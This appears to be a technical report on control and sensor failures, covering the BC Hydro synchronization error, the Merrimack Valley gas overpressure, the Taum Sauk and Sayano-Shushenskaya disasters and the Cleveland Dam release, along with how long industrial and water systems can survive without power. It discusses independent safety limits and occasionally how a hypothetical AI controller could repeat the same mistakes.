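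The synchronizer, the synchroscope and the synchronism-check relay all took their voltage reading from the same miswired transformer, so changing from automatic to manual closing gave the crew no independent check. An AI agent that compared the three instruments would also have found them in agreement, and could have noticed the mistake only from other evidence, such as the huge current after the first closing.

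At another plant, where the control room was about 30 metres from the generator, staff first reported a perfect closing when it had been 180 degrees out of phase. A relay disconnected the machine in about a tenth of a second, but only by luck, because the current had distorted the relay's measurements. In a third case, after a similar accidental trip, staff looked for a short circuit inside the generator and took a long time to work out that there was none.

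A suspected bad closing therefore takes a machine out of service for a while, even if it caused no damage. Engineers have to check the shaft, bearings, couplings and windings, and take oil samples from the transformer. On a large generator, just removing and refitting its electrical links can take nearly a day.

### Safeguards against a bad closing

A synchronism-check relay compares the voltages on the two sides of an open breaker and lets a closing command through only if the phase angle between them is small. Many also check the voltage and frequency differences. If the relay's contact is wired into the breaker's closing circuit, it blocks a badly timed command whether a person, an automatic controller or an AI agent sent it. Some older relays infer the frequency difference from how long the angle stays small. IEEE PSRC advises against these and prefers relays that measure the difference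 directly.

BC Hydro's relay worked but received a false reading. Nagpal and colleagues recommend giving the synchronizer and the check relay separate instrument transformers and wiring, so that one mistake cannot give both a false reading. Engineers can also test for such mistakes by energising both sides of the breaker from the same source, in which case every instrument should show that the waves match. IEEE PSRC also suggests rehearsing the first closing with an isolating switch open, so that the generator cannot join the grid. In this rehearsal, the operator first tries to close the breaker with the two sides 180 degrees out of phase, to confirm that the relay blocks the command.

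Automatic reclosing needs its own safeguards. Many line breakers close again after a fault because lightning and similar causes pass quickly. A delay before reclosing gives a generator's protection system time to disconnect the generator if it has lost step with the grid. Near a power station, engineers can also set the far end of the line to reconnect first. The breaker at the generator's end then closes only if the line stays live and the voltages match, so the generator doesn't feed a short circuit that hasn't cleared. The drawback is that the line stays out of service longer.

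A lockout keeps a breaker open after a trip until someone resets it, preferably after finding the cause. EPRI also lists a monitor that tracks how a breaker opens and closes and can lock it out. A lockout may turn an interruption of seconds into one of hours, but it prevents a series of closings like the one that destroyed the Idaho generator. The longer interruption is usually worth accepting because a repair can take months.

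If a bad closing happens anyway, a relay can detect the surge of current just after the breaker closes and disconnect the generator. BC Hydro had used such a scheme for at least 20 years, but not on the 500,000-volt breaker. A breaker interrupts alternating current as it passes through zero, and the temporary direct current after a bad closing can prevent the total current from reaching zero for several cycles. In ten years, five of BC Hydro's fairly new 500,000-volt breakers had failed while interrupting currents with even small offsets of this kind. The utility ruled out tripping the 500,000-volt breaker as unsafe. Nagpal and colleagues suggest tripping the generator's own lower-voltage breaker instead, or at least sounding an alarm, which could have prevented the second closing.

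## Gas network overpressure and the slow work of relighting homes

A gas network can take longer to restart than an electricity grid, even if nothing has broken, because crews have to visit every home before gas can safely flow again. Too much pressure is worse than too little, since it can start fires in many homes at once. This happened in Massachusetts in 2018, after two working regulators responded to a false reading.

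### How a regulator holds the pressure

In an older low-pressure network, the mains under the street carry gas at the pressure that appliances use, about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. Regulator stations feed these mains from pipes at much higher pressure. In the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston, 14 stations lowered the pressure from about 75 psi, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

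A regulator is a valve that adjusts itself. A thin pipe called a sensing line connects it to the main, so that the main's pressure works against a spring or similar mechanism. When customers use more gas, the pressure in the main falls and the valve opens further, until enough gas flows in to restore the pressure. In simplified form, the valve moves at the rate

dx/dt = k × (P_set − P_sensed)

where x is how far the valve is open, P_set is the target pressure, P_sensed is the pressure in the sensing line and k is how strongly the regulator reacts. The valve stops moving when the two pressures are equal. If the sensed pressure stays at zero, they never become equal and the valve opens all the way.

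Each station in the Merrimack Valley had two regulators in series. The worker regulator controlled the pressure. The monitor regulator had a slightly higher target and took over if the worker regulator let too much gas through. At the station on Winthrop Avenue in Lawrence, the targets were 11 and 14 inches of water column (about 0.4 and 0.5 psi), according to the Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities' *Incident Report* (2022).

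The houses had no regulators of their own, so any rise in the main's pressure would send more gas into every house (Herdes and Campbell, 2020, *Independent Assessment of Columbia Gas of Massachusetts’ Merrimack Valley Restoration Program*). The flow through a burner's small opening grows roughly with the square root of the pressure, so five times the normal pressure pushes out about 2.2 times as much gas. Oversized flames can set fire to things near the appliance. In Centralia, Missouri, after a digger broke a sensing line in 1982, some pilot lights grew and started fires, while others blew out and let unburnt gas escape indoors.

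A high-pressure network has a regulator at each customer's meter, so a rise in the main's pressure is unlikely to affect many homes.

### The Merrimack Valley accident

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts was replacing an old cast iron main in Lawrence with a plastic one. It had laid the plastic main in 2016 and joined it to the old one, but the pressure-sensing lines at the Winthrop Avenue station still ran to the old main. The pressure reading stayed correct as long as gas could flow between the two mains. Shortly before 4 p.m. on 13 September 2018, a crew half a mile from the station closed the valves on the bypass pipe between the mains and cut it, as instructed.

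When pressure in the retired main fell, both regulators at Winthrop Avenue opened in response. The extra gas went into the plastic main and could not reach the retired one to raise the pressure reading, so the regulators opened fully. Regulators at the other 13 stations could close, but they could not remove gas from the network.

The regulators worked as designed. The NTSB found no defects in them, and the station met the federal rules on overpressure protection. The monitor regulator didn't prevent the overpressure because its sensing line ran to the same retired main as the worker regulator's. BC Hydro's synchronizing equipment had the same weakness because three instruments relied on one miswired transformer. An AI agent that controlled the valves using only this pressure reading would probably have opened them too. False level readings similarly led to the overfilling of the Taum Sauk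 reservoir in Missouri in 2005.

The company's control room in Ohio received the first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m., and the controller called a local technician two minutes later. The controller could see the pressure but could not operate the valves remotely. Lawrence's fire department was receiving calls about fires by 4:11. At 4:30, a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and shut them off. At 5:19, another employee still measured 2.5 psi in a nearby home, about five times the normal pressure, so the peak was probably higher.

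One house exploded, and its chimney fell on a car, killing 18-year-old Leonel Rondon. Another 22 people went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Most of the damage came from fires that started at gas appliances. The company shut off gas to 10,894 customers, including 2,447 outside the immediate area as a precaution.

Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, had warned staff in 2015 that a broken or isolated sensing line could cause a catastrophic overpressure. But the notice required staff to consult specialists only about digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away. In 2016 a construction leader wrote that the sensing lines would eventually have to move, but nobody added this to the work plan. Nearly all the project's staff then changed during a long delay. NiSource partly blamed the delay for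 the accident, but the NTSB disagreed, because the same plan would have caused the same accident two years earlier. A gas company in El Paso, Texas, had made almost exactly the same mistake in 1977.

### Three months of restoration

Stopping the gas took all night. Crews reported at 7:24 p.m. that they had closed the valves to the regulator stations, but one valve was still partly open, and the company could not confirm a full shutdown until 6:27 the next morning.

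The electricity company had meanwhile cut power to about 18,000 households to keep sparks from igniting leaking gas. Mobile phone towers and fire stations also lost power, and some of them had backup generators that ran on natural gas, according to the state's *2018 Merrimack Valley Gas Explosions After Action Report* (2020). Workers had to bring in other generators before the batteries ran out.

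From midnight, teams of gas technicians, firefighters and locksmiths went from house to house, shutting meters and checking for trapped gas. Columbia Gas could not give them a list of affected homes, so they had to check every home in the area, about 8,000 meters. Other gas companies sent 643 technicians and supervisors. The governor's administration put another utility, Eversource, in charge of this stage. Officials, who had asked more than 50,000 people to leave, let them return on the morning of 16 September. Most had electricity again, but no gas for heating or hot water.

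Crews then had to purge the old mains. Natural gas can burn when it makes up roughly 5 to 15% of a mixture with air, so a partly emptied pipe can be more dangerous than a full one. Between 21 September and 3 October, they blew air through the network in eight zones until detectors at the vents showed no gas.

Columbia Gas then laid about 46 miles of new main, and tested and reused another 12 miles of plastic pipe. The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities says the company did this because the excess pressure had damaged the network's integrity. But the company had already been replacing its cast iron pipes, and it used the opportunity to convert the area to high pressure, with a regulator for each customer. Some of the work was therefore an upgrade, and repairing the old network might have been faster.

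The restoration employed about 5,000 people, with nearly 1,200 in the field on a typical day. Herdes and Campbell describe two parallel programmes, one for the pipes up to the meter and one for the meters, indoor pipes and appliances. The first finished on 29 October, about three weeks early. ENR's *Gas Service Nearly Fully Restored About 14 Weeks After Mass. Pipeline Explosions* reports that the company still had to move its target for full service from 19 November to 19 December.

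The work inside the houses took longer. Crews had to move indoor meters outside, fit new pipes and repair or replace boilers, water heaters and stoves. A house counted as ready once at least one appliance could be relit. By 26 December, crews had relit 7,083 of the 7,113 affected services. About 2,300 families had moved into hotels, flats or trailers in the meantime.

Repairing appliances first and replacing them later helped some people get heat sooner. About 900 customers spent the winter with repaired heating equipment, and roughly 7,000 received new equipment in 2018, according to the Associated Press' *Gas company replacing heating equipment damaged in Merrimack Valley disaster*. The gas company finished the remaining replacements in August 2019.

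The speed of the work also caused problems. By 21 December 2018, Columbia Gas had found 45 leaks in the new pipes. In 2019 it checked 4,892 old service lines, the small pipes from the main to each building, and found that about 921 needed more work to be properly retired. Herdes and Campbell found gaps in the pressure-test records but judged the new network safer than the cast iron one.

### Newport's outage from low pressure

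On 21 January 2019, four months after the Merrimack Valley accident, the gas supply failed in Newport, Rhode Island, with little sign of damage to the local network. Cold weather raised demand while a power system failed at a liquefied natural gas storage plant in Providence. A programming problem also caused a valve to malfunction at a meter station in Massachusetts, according to NewsRadio RI's *Report Released On Aquidneck Island Gas Outage* (2019). As the pressure fell, customers in scattered parts of Newport lost gas. The utility, National Grid, then shut off the whole low-pressure network, partly because a portable gas supply was not ready, according to the *Summary Report* by PHMSA, the federal pipeline safety regulator.

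Low pressure is dangerous because it can put out burners and pilot lights. When the pressure returns, gas can escape from any appliance without a working automatic shut-off. Crews therefore have to close every customer's meter before they refill the mains and push out any air. They then return to each home, check for leaks, purge the indoor pipes and light the appliances one by one. If nobody is in, they have to come back.

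The outage affected 7,455 customers and lasted seven days, according to the Rhode Island Division of Public Utilities and Carriers. The Associated Press (2019) reported that National Grid began to refill the network only on Friday, four days after shutting it off, and that by Sunday morning it had relit appliances for about 80% of the roughly 6,400 affected customers in Newport. National Grid (2019) says a thousand of its employees took part in the response, and the outage cost the company $25 million.

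### Why the number of homes matters

The time that crews need for these visits is roughly

T(visits) = N × w / C

where N is the number of homes, w is the crew-hours of work at each home and C is the crew-hours available per day. The size of the original fault is not in the formula. In the Merrimack Valley, a technician shut off the faulty supply about half an hour after the pressure rose, but most of the work was still to come.

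Newport and the Merrimack Valley had similar numbers of customers to relight, but restoration took a week in Newport and more than three months in the Merrimack Valley, mainly because the Merrimack Valley needed new pipes and so much work in each home. When little is broken, the number of homes also affects how long restoration takes. In Wellston, Ohio, an operator's error in 2012 left just over 300 customers without gas for 14 hours. Newport had about 25 times as many customers, and its outage lasted 12 times as long. The outage probably didn't grow in proportion to the number of customers because a larger outage brings in more crews.

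Newport's crews relit about 5,100 homes in roughly two days. At that pace, a city with 100,000 homes would need about 40 days for relighting alone. More crews would shorten this, but a utility can bring in only so many, and if several cities lost gas at once, they would compete for the same technicians.

A gas outage could therefore last for weeks without any physical damage, whereas closing one breaker can restore electricity to thousands of homes. Because recovery is so slow, shutting down a gas network to protect it is much more disruptive than tripping a power line.

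### Safeguards since 2018

One safeguard against overpressure is a slam-shut valve, which closes when the pressure passes a limit and stays closed until someone resets it. Columbia Gas began adding them to its low-pressure stations in 2019. The valve needs a correct pressure reading that is separate from the regulators' reading, or the mistake that gives them a false reading will give it one too. Closing the valve can also cut off supply. In a network with 14 stations, the others may be able to keep the pressure up, but a network with only one or two could lose supply, as Newport's did.

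NiSource also mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and told the NTSB that it was installing automatic pressure control and remote monitoring on every low-pressure network. It tightened its procedures for connecting new mains after the NTSB urged it to monitor the pressure continually during such work and keep people ready to shut off the gas.

Since the end of 2018, Massachusetts has required a licensed engineer to approve plans for gas work that could endanger the public. The NTSB recommended that 34 other states also end their exemptions. The benefit depends on how closely the engineer checks the plan. Two licensed engineers were already involved in the Lawrence project, and one told investigators that he did not look at every step of every project.

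Federal rules have changed more slowly. Congress called for new ones in 2020, in a law that includes an act named after Leonel Rondon. PHMSA's *Safety of Gas Distribution Pipelines and Other Pipeline Safety Initiatives* (2023) proposed changes to operators' safety programmes, manuals and emergency plans. According to EnergyWorldNet's *The Distribution Rule Advances*, the proposal would also require a second form of overpressure protection and remote pressure monitoring, but only at low-pressure regulator stations that are new, replaced, relocated or otherwise changed.

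A federal advisory committee considered the proposal in May 2026. Its seven votes were all unanimous, but five came with conditions, according to the training company ITS (2026). Most of the conditions would keep the rule closer to what Congress had ordered. PHMSA's *PIPES Act 2020 Web Chart* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the planned publication date for the final rule, more than eight years after the accident.

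## Dam and hydropower failures from control and sensor errors

A wrong command at a hydropower plant can cause harm that no later command can undo, even if all the equipment still works. Grid operators can usually reclose a breaker that tripped by mistake, but closing a dam's gate doesn't stop the water already released from moving downstream, where people may be fishing or camping. Pumping can also be dangerous, because it adds water to a reservoir that may not be able to hold it.

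The energy stored in a reservoir is

E = ρ × g × V × h

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, V is the volume and h is the height the water can fall. Taum Sauk, in Missouri, is a pumped-storage plant, which pumps water up to a mountaintop reservoir when demand is low and lets it run back through turbines when demand is high. The upper reservoir held about 5.4 million cubic metres, roughly 250 metres above the lower one. That is about 3,700 megawatt-hours, or eight hours of the plant's full output. On 14 December 2005 the reservoir burst and emptied in about 25 minutes.

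### How Taum Sauk overflowed

No river fed the upper reservoir, and it had no spillway to release excess water safely. Only stopping the pumps in time kept the water from going over the wall. The plant's owner, AmerenUE, normally filled the reservoir to within a foot of the wall's lowest point, which left about 15 minutes before an overflow if one pump kept running.

In 2004 AmerenUE lined the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk with a plastic membrane to reduce leaks and installed new level sensors. Bolts would have pierced the liner, so the pipes holding the sensors were tied to two steel cables that were anchored only at the top and bottom of the slope. In *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, an independent investigation for the US energy regulator, Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) say they think currents from the pumps pushed these pipes out of line.

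The sensors measured pressure, which gives the depth of water above them. The software then calculated

water level = height of the sensor + depth of water above it

The sensors hung on cables from the top of the wall, so they rose when the pipes bowed sideways. The software still used their old height, so the reading was too low by the distance they had risen. By mid-December the error was about four feet.

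Staff already knew part of the problem. On 25 September, waves from the remnants of Hurricane Rita washed over the wall, and two days later staff found calm water within four inches of the top. They added 0.4 feet to the readings and dropped one of the three sensors, which disagreed with the others. In early October they discovered that the pipes had bowed, and lowered the pumps' shutdown level by two feet. They left the repair for the following spring and checked the level by eye once a week. The plant's superintendent warned at least ten colleagues by email that the reservoir could overflow, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems*. One of them, a vice president, later said managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough. The two-foot correction was not enough because the pipes kept moving.

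The last warning came on the evening of 13 December, when the indicated level stayed flat for about 12 minutes with both pumps running, although the water should have risen about two feet. FERC staff's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) found that the software recorded such readings but had no alarm for an implausible rate of rise. An AI agent or a few lines of ordinary code could have caught the mistake by comparing the pumping with the level.

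At 5:15 the next morning, a remote operator stopped the last pump, just before it would have stopped automatically. The water level reading was more than three feet below the lowest point of the wall, but the water was about eight inches above that point.

### Why the backup did not stop the pumps

AmerenUE also had two backup probes that completed an electrical circuit when water touched them. In November 2004 they were 1.0 and 0.8 feet below the wall's lowest point, and either could stop the pumps. Staff later raised them to avoid false trips, though Hendron and colleagues could not establish exactly when. By December 2005 they were about 0.4 and 0.7 feet above the lowest point. The wall had settled unevenly over four decades, and whoever set the probes apparently had not allowed for this. The upper probe was higher than 33 of the wall's panels.

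Staff had also changed the software so that both probes had to stay wet for 60 seconds before the pumps would stop. The lower probe probably did get wet, but the upper one apparently did not. Suppose each probe has a probability p of failing to respond, independently of the other. The chance that the backup fails is then

p² if either probe can stop the pumps

2p − p² if both must respond

With p at 1%, the change raises the chance of failure roughly 200-fold, from 0.01% to about 2%. Staff made the change because it makes false trips rarer. A common compromise, requiring any two of three probes to respond, would fail about 0.03% of the time. None of these arrangements helps if all the probes are too high, which is a common-cause failure.

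FERC calculates that if either probe alone could have stopped the pumps after ten seconds, the lower one would have kept the water about 3.6 inches below the peak it reached. The water would still have gone over the wall, and it is unclear whether the dam would have survived. At their original heights, the probes would have prevented the overflow. An AI agent assigned to reduce needless shutdowns might make the same changes, and the danger would not become apparent until the main sensors failed.

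### The flood and the rebuilding

The overflow eroded the steep bank of loose rock under the wall until a gap of roughly 700 feet opened. The flow peaked at about 7,700 cubic metres a second within ten minutes. Hendron and colleagues note that operators had also overfilled a similar reservoir at Cabin Creek, Colorado, which survived, probably because its bank was less steep and consisted of cleaner, compacted rock. They conclude that a spillway large enough for both pumps would have prevented the Taum Sauk failure.

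The flood swept away the home of a state park superintendent while he, his wife and their three small children were inside. All five survived, although the children were in critical condition when they reached hospital. The park had almost 250,000 visitors a year, but the flood came before dawn in December, when the campground was nearly empty. The lower reservoir also had room for most of the flood because its water had just been pumped up the mountain. The National Weather Service learned of the breach about an hour after it happened, too late to warn anyone in the park.

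AmerenUE needed four years and four months to bring the plant back. *Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Energy Center* (Witt) reports that the regulator gave permission to rebuild in August 2007, 20 months after the breach. Pouring the concrete took about another two years, and the plant returned to commercial operation in April 2010. A factory order for a large transformer seldom takes that long. The new reservoir cost $490 million (UPI, 2010). Some of the damage was permanent on any human timescale, because the water had scoured a strip of mountainside up to 200 yards wide down to bedrock, and FERC did not expect the forest there to grow back.

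### Worn bolts and load control at Sayano-Shushenskaya

On 17 August 2009, a turbine broke loose at Sayano-Shushenskaya, Russia's largest hydroelectric plant, and the flood through the machine hall killed 75 workers. According to Claims Journal (2009), a 1,500-ton part flew 14 metres into the air. Problems with maintenance and control both contributed.

The maintenance failure involved the bolts that held down Unit 2's turbine cover against the water pressure below. Repeated vibration had gradually cracked them through metal fatigue. The Moscow Times article *The Dam Buck Stops Nowhere* reports that of 49 bolts, 41 had fatigue fractures, six were missing and only two were normal. A proper inspection should have found this damage long before the accident.

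Control decisions determined how hard the weakened unit had to work. The plant was helping to balance the grid, and an automatic system divided the changes in output among its generators. Large water turbines shake at some outputs, and frequent changes can take them through that range repeatedly. Water Power Magazine reports that the plant's output swung between 2,800 and 4,400 MW during the night, and that Unit 2, as the lead unit, had the largest swings. The unit had a new governor and new load control. Its newly installed vibration monitor was out of service, and control-room operators did not consider vibration when deciding how to run the unit.

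Unit 2 exceeded its safe vibration level six times in about nine hours, according to The Moscow Times. Staff felt a tremor at 8:00 a.m., and an engineer then reduced the unit's power but kept it running. The cover tore off at 8:13. Closing the upper water gate would plausibly have averted the disaster, as the newspaper argues, but the engineer would have had to recognise within minutes that the shaking was more dangerous than it had been all night.

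If the bolts had been sound, the night's load changes would probably not have torn off the cover. Even with worn bolts, an automatic shutdown for high vibration would probably have limited the loss to one unit, out of service for repair. The load controller used a damaged machine without any measure of its condition, and an AI agent that allocates load by efficiency or response speed could make the same mistake. The official explanation is incomplete, however. Water Power Magazine points out that the Russian regulator's report did not address why two other units suffered similar destruction.

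The flood and short circuits disabled the whole plant, which had been producing 4,140 MW from eight of its ten units, according to Engineering New Zealand (2022). The owner, RusHydro, restarted the first unit within months but did not finish reconstruction until late 2014, more than five years after the accident.

### The Cleveland Dam gate

Two people died below Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver on 1 October 2020, although the dam did not break. Its spillway had a 21-metre-wide drum gate, a hollow steel gate that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. Draining the chamber lowers the gate and lets reservoir water spill over it.

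In 2020, the gate at Cleveland Dam in British Columbia lowered unexpectedly during maintenance. The case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* reports that the river's flow rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second and its level from 1.8 to 4 metres. North Shore News' *Metro Vancouver updates investigation of Cleveland Dam tragedy* puts the flow at more than 400 cubic metres a second. A witness described the water rising about three metres in three minutes. The canyon walls are almost vertical in places, and the water swept at least five people downstream, killing Ryan Nickerson, 61, and his son Hugh, 27.

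Daily Hive (2020) reported that staff raised the gate by hand to stop the flow. A command could reverse the equipment failure, but the people in the river had only minutes. The dam's owner, Metro Vancouver, said in *Cleveland Dam Updates* that the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. It later dismissed three employees.

The gate had lowered unexpectedly before, in 2001, trapping four fishermen, and Metro Vancouver then replaced its mechanical controls with electronic ones. After another unexpected release in 2002, Metro Vancouver added more sensors and internal alarms but decided against a public warning system because of technical difficulties. CTV News' *Most recent reports show Metro Vancouver fell behind safety recommendations* found that several recommendations from a 2009 safety review were still open in 2016. Metro Vancouver did not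 install public alarms along the river or an emergency override for the gate until after the deaths.

### When a wrong gate position does little harm

In April 2025, hackers opened a gate at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing about 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone stopped it. *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (Adomaitis) reports no injuries. The small size of the release, about 7,200 cubic metres in total, explains why no one was hurt. Cleveland Dam's gate added that much to the Capilano River roughly every half minute, so a four-hour response there would have been far too slow. The Norwegian river was also far below its flood capacity, according to Water Power Magazine.

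Keeping a gate shut can be just as dangerous. In August 2023, after days of heavy rain, the automatic system at another Norwegian dam, Braskereidfoss, failed to open the floodgates, and the river rose and broke through part of the dam (West Hawaii Today, *Dam in Norway partially bursts after days of heavy rain*, 2023). No gate position is therefore safe in all conditions, whereas a pump filling a reservoir can nearly always stop safely.

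### Independent limits and the time to act

| Case | Independent limit device | Speed of the hazard | What could still be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk | Backup probes, set too high | Months of sensor drift, then about 20 minutes or less of overflow | Stopping the pumps earlier would have prevented the breach |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya | Vibration monitor out of service | Gradual fatigue, then 13 minutes from tremor to failure | Staff could have shut the unit down until the cover failed |
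| Cleveland Dam | Internal alarms, with an override added only afterwards | Minutes | Closing the gate stopped the release, too late for two people |
| Bremanger | Not reported, but the flow was small | No dangerous rise in four hours | Closing the gate ended the incident |

At Taum Sauk and Sayano-Shushenskaya, warning signs were present for hours or weeks before the failures, and a working limit device could have acted on them. At Cleveland Dam, the harm followed the faulty gate movement almost immediately, so protection would have had to block or slow the gate itself.

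A limit device needs its own sensor reading, which the backup gas regulator in the Merrimack Valley lacked. At the rebuilt Taum Sauk, Witt lists pressure and radar sensors for normal control, and separate conductivity probes and a mechanical float switch for protection. These work on different physical principles, so one loose pipe should not make them all misread the water level. Cameras also show the water against a painted gauge. According to Ameren (2010), if all of this fails, an overflow structure carries excess water into a creek without damaging the dam. The structure needs no reading or command, so it would protect the dam equally well from a faulty sensor, a careless operator or an AI agent that kept pumping.

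Gates need a different kind of limit, because operators must still be able to open them in a flood. A device that limits how fast a gate can open would make the river rise slowly enough for people to leave, and sirens could start before the gate moves. The device would have to allow faster opening when the reservoir is dangerously high, and it should use a separate level sensor to detect this. Otherwise, one false reading could both open the gate and remove the limit on its speed.

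## How long plants, water, heating and nuclear systems survive without power

Losing electricity usually does damage more slowly than a wrong command to a dam, which can kill people within minutes. Many industrial and public systems need continuous heat, cooling or pressure, and during an outage they rely on a reserve, such as the heat in a furnace, the water in a tank or the charge in a battery. If the reserve runs out before the power returns, the outage causes physical damage that takes long after that to repair.

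### How a reserve runs down

For a tank or a battery, the time until it is empty is

t = S / D

where S is the amount stored and D is the rate at which customers or equipment use it up.

Heat runs down differently, because an object loses heat more slowly as it approaches the temperature of its surroundings. Its temperature after a time t without heating is roughly

T(t) = Ta + (T0 − Ta) × e^(−t/τ)

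where T0 is the starting temperature, Ta is the temperature of the surroundings and τ is the time constant. After one time constant, the object has lost 63% of its original temperature difference. Heavy, well-insulated objects have long time constants.

If a block of flats loses its heating at 20 °C when it is −20 °C outside, the formula gives a fall to 12 °C after 0.22τ and to freezing point after 0.69τ, where τ is the building's time constant. With an assumed time constant of 50 hours, that is 11 hours and 35 hours. A heavier building with a time constant of 100 hours would take twice as long. At −5 °C outside, the first building would take 80 hours to reach freezing point instead of 35. Pipes in outer walls, attics and stairwells can freeze sooner because these places are colder than the rooms.

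### Potlines and furnaces

An aluminium smelter makes metal in hundreds of steel vessels called pots. A strong current passes through each pot's molten electrolyte, separating aluminium from oxygen and keeping the pot hot. The pots are wired in series as a potline, so a power failure stops the whole line at once.

Smelter pots are heavy and well insulated, but their electrolyte runs at about 960 °C, only perhaps 15 degrees above the temperature at which it starts to solidify. Even if a pot had a time constant of 100 hours, it would lose those 15 degrees in about an hour and a half. Solidifying releases heat, which slows the cooling, so the pot does not turn solid straight away. Smelters can therefore usually tolerate a short interruption but not one of many hours.

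On 1 December 2016, a transmission network fault cut power to the Portland aluminium smelter in Victoria, Australia, for about five and a half hours. The outage halted one of the two potlines, and the owner, Alcoa, expected the other to be unstable (Mining Weekly, *Power outage shuts potline at Alcoa’s Portland smelter*). Metal solidified in more than 200 pots (AlCircle, *Alcoa starts 2017 with uncertainty over Portland smelter and Suralco shut down*). In the following weeks the plant ran at less than 30% of capacity (Engineering News, *Alcoa says Australia aluminium smelter running at 30% capacity*), compared with nearly 85% before the fault.

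The smelter returned to full production in October 2017, about ten months after the outage, which had lasted less than a working day. Engineering News' *Portland back to full capacity* gives the smelter's rated output as 385,000 tonnes a year. If output stayed at 30% through December and then rose evenly, the outage reduced production by roughly 100,000 tonnes of aluminium, or three and a half months' output.

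Frozen metal explains only part of those ten months. The smelter was already struggling with low aluminium prices and more expensive electricity, and Alcoa began the restart only in January, when it reached a deal on government support. But a Brazilian smelter expected a similarly long recovery. A failure in the Albras plant's internal power distribution shut one of its four lines in February 2022, removing 110,000 tonnes of annual capacity, S&P Global reported. The owners had begun restarting pots by April but did not expect normal output until the last quarter of the year, according to S&P Global. Crews have to clear or remelt the solid metal, check each pot's lining for cracks and restart the pots a few at a time, so a frozen line would probably take many months to recover even at a profitable plant.

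A power failure can also damage glass furnaces and blast furnaces, although fuel supplies most of their heat. A glass furnace needs electricity for its fans and controls, and if the glass sets, it contracts and can crack the brickwork. A blast furnace needs power for the air blast and the water that cools its walls. With warning, its crew can load extra coke, seal the furnace and keep it hot for days or weeks. If the power fails suddenly, they have no time to do this, and iron and slag can solidify at the bottom.

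Cutting power to a smelter is therefore reversible only for the first few hours. Grid operators sometimes disconnect large factories to protect everyone else's supply, and an AI agent rationing power might reasonably do the same. The agent would need data on how long each factory can go without power, because a plan that minimises the number of customers without power could leave one smelter off for six hours when six smelters could each have been off for one hour without damage.

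### Chip factories and interruptions of under a second

Chip factories can tolerate almost no interruption in power. Their machines keep vacuums, gas flows and temperatures within narrow limits while processing silicon wafers, and a brief dip in voltage can upset all of these at once. The chipmaker NXP says losing a utility for even a fraction of a second pauses its machines and forces a full recheck of equipment and product.

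At 5:21 a.m. on 8 December 2010, the voltage dropped for 0.07 seconds at Toshiba's memory-chip plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant's uninterruptible power supply, which should have covered the gap, apparently failed. Charette, in *A 0.07-Second Power Problem at Toshiba Chip Plant*, reports that the plant was close to normal operation again at 3 p.m. on 10 December, about 58 hours later. Toshiba expected to ship 20% less flash memory for the next two months, mainly because the dip had ruined chips partway through production.

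A 13-minute outage hit the same site on 15 June 2019. Two weeks later, Toshiba Memory's *Notice Regarding Production Status of Yokkaichi Operations* (2019) forecast that the vast majority of the equipment would be running by mid-July. Shilov (2019), in *Western Digital*, reports that the outage damaged machines as well as wafers, and that nearly all the production lines were back to normal by the end of July. Western Digital (2019), which shared the plant's output, expected to lose about six exabytes of flash memory, most of it in the following quarter. A wafer spends weeks or months in the factory, so the shortage reaches customers well after the power returns.

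The outage cost Western Digital $145 million in the quarter to June, and the company forecast another $170 million to $190 million for the next quarter. These figures don't include Toshiba Memory's losses.

The length of an interruption does not reliably predict the recovery time. The 2019 outage lasted about 11,000 times as long as the 2010 dip, but recovery took only about 20 times as long. Another Japanese chip plant, in Iwate, lost power on 11 September 2022 and was expected to return to full production within six days, according to Toshiba's *Impact of Power Outage on Operations at Japan Semiconductor’s Iwate Operations* (2022). Once the machines have stopped, recovery depends mostly on how many of them need repair or recalibration. Batteries that cover the first seconds therefore help a chip factory far more than restoring the grid quickly.

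### Water supply

Many towns store treated water in raised tanks or hilltop reservoirs, so gravity keeps up the pressure when the pumps stop. If a town uses 500 cubic metres an hour and has 10,000 in storage, its supply would last 20 hours. If burst pipes leak another 500 cubic metres an hour, it would last only ten. The upper floors of tall buildings can lose water much sooner, because they rely on the building's own pumps.

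Low pressure can contaminate the water supply even if the mains don't run dry. Pressure inside the mains normally pushes water out through any leaks. If it falls far enough, dirty groundwater can seep in through the same leaks, and water from boilers or garden hoses can flow backwards into the supply. Many American utilities use 20 psi as the minimum safe pressure. When pressure drops below that, they usually issue a boil-water notice, which tells customers to boil water before drinking it or cooking with it.

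A boil-water notice outlasts the power cut because the utility first has to mend leaks, refill the tanks, restore the pressure and flush the mains. It then takes water samples and waits about a day to see whether bacteria grow in them. If any sample is bad, the utility has to start the tests again.

In Texas in February 2021, power cuts stopped pumps and treatment works while the cold was bursting pipes and people were leaving taps dripping to keep their own pipes from freezing. Storage tanks drained faster than the works could refill them. Utilities told millions of people to boil their water, and in several large cities the notices stayed in force for days after most homes had electricity again.

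Pumps are fairly easy to back up. At one site in the Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv, the water utility combined 38 kW of solar panels with a 205 kWh battery, and on 14 January 2026 the pumps kept running through a grid blackout of about 12 hours. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) reports that the panels produced 344 kWh between 5 and 15 January, about 17% of the site's demand. That implies an average demand of nearly 8 kW, so a full battery could run the pumps for about 27 hours without sun. A big city's pumping stations need far more power than this small site. Zaporizhzhia has installed four gas-fired generators of 1.5 MW each for its water utility and hospitals.

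### District heating and frozen pipes

In a district heating network, a central plant heats water and pumps it through underground mains to radiators in many buildings. A power failure can stop the heat even if the plant still has fuel, because both the network and the buildings need electric pumps.

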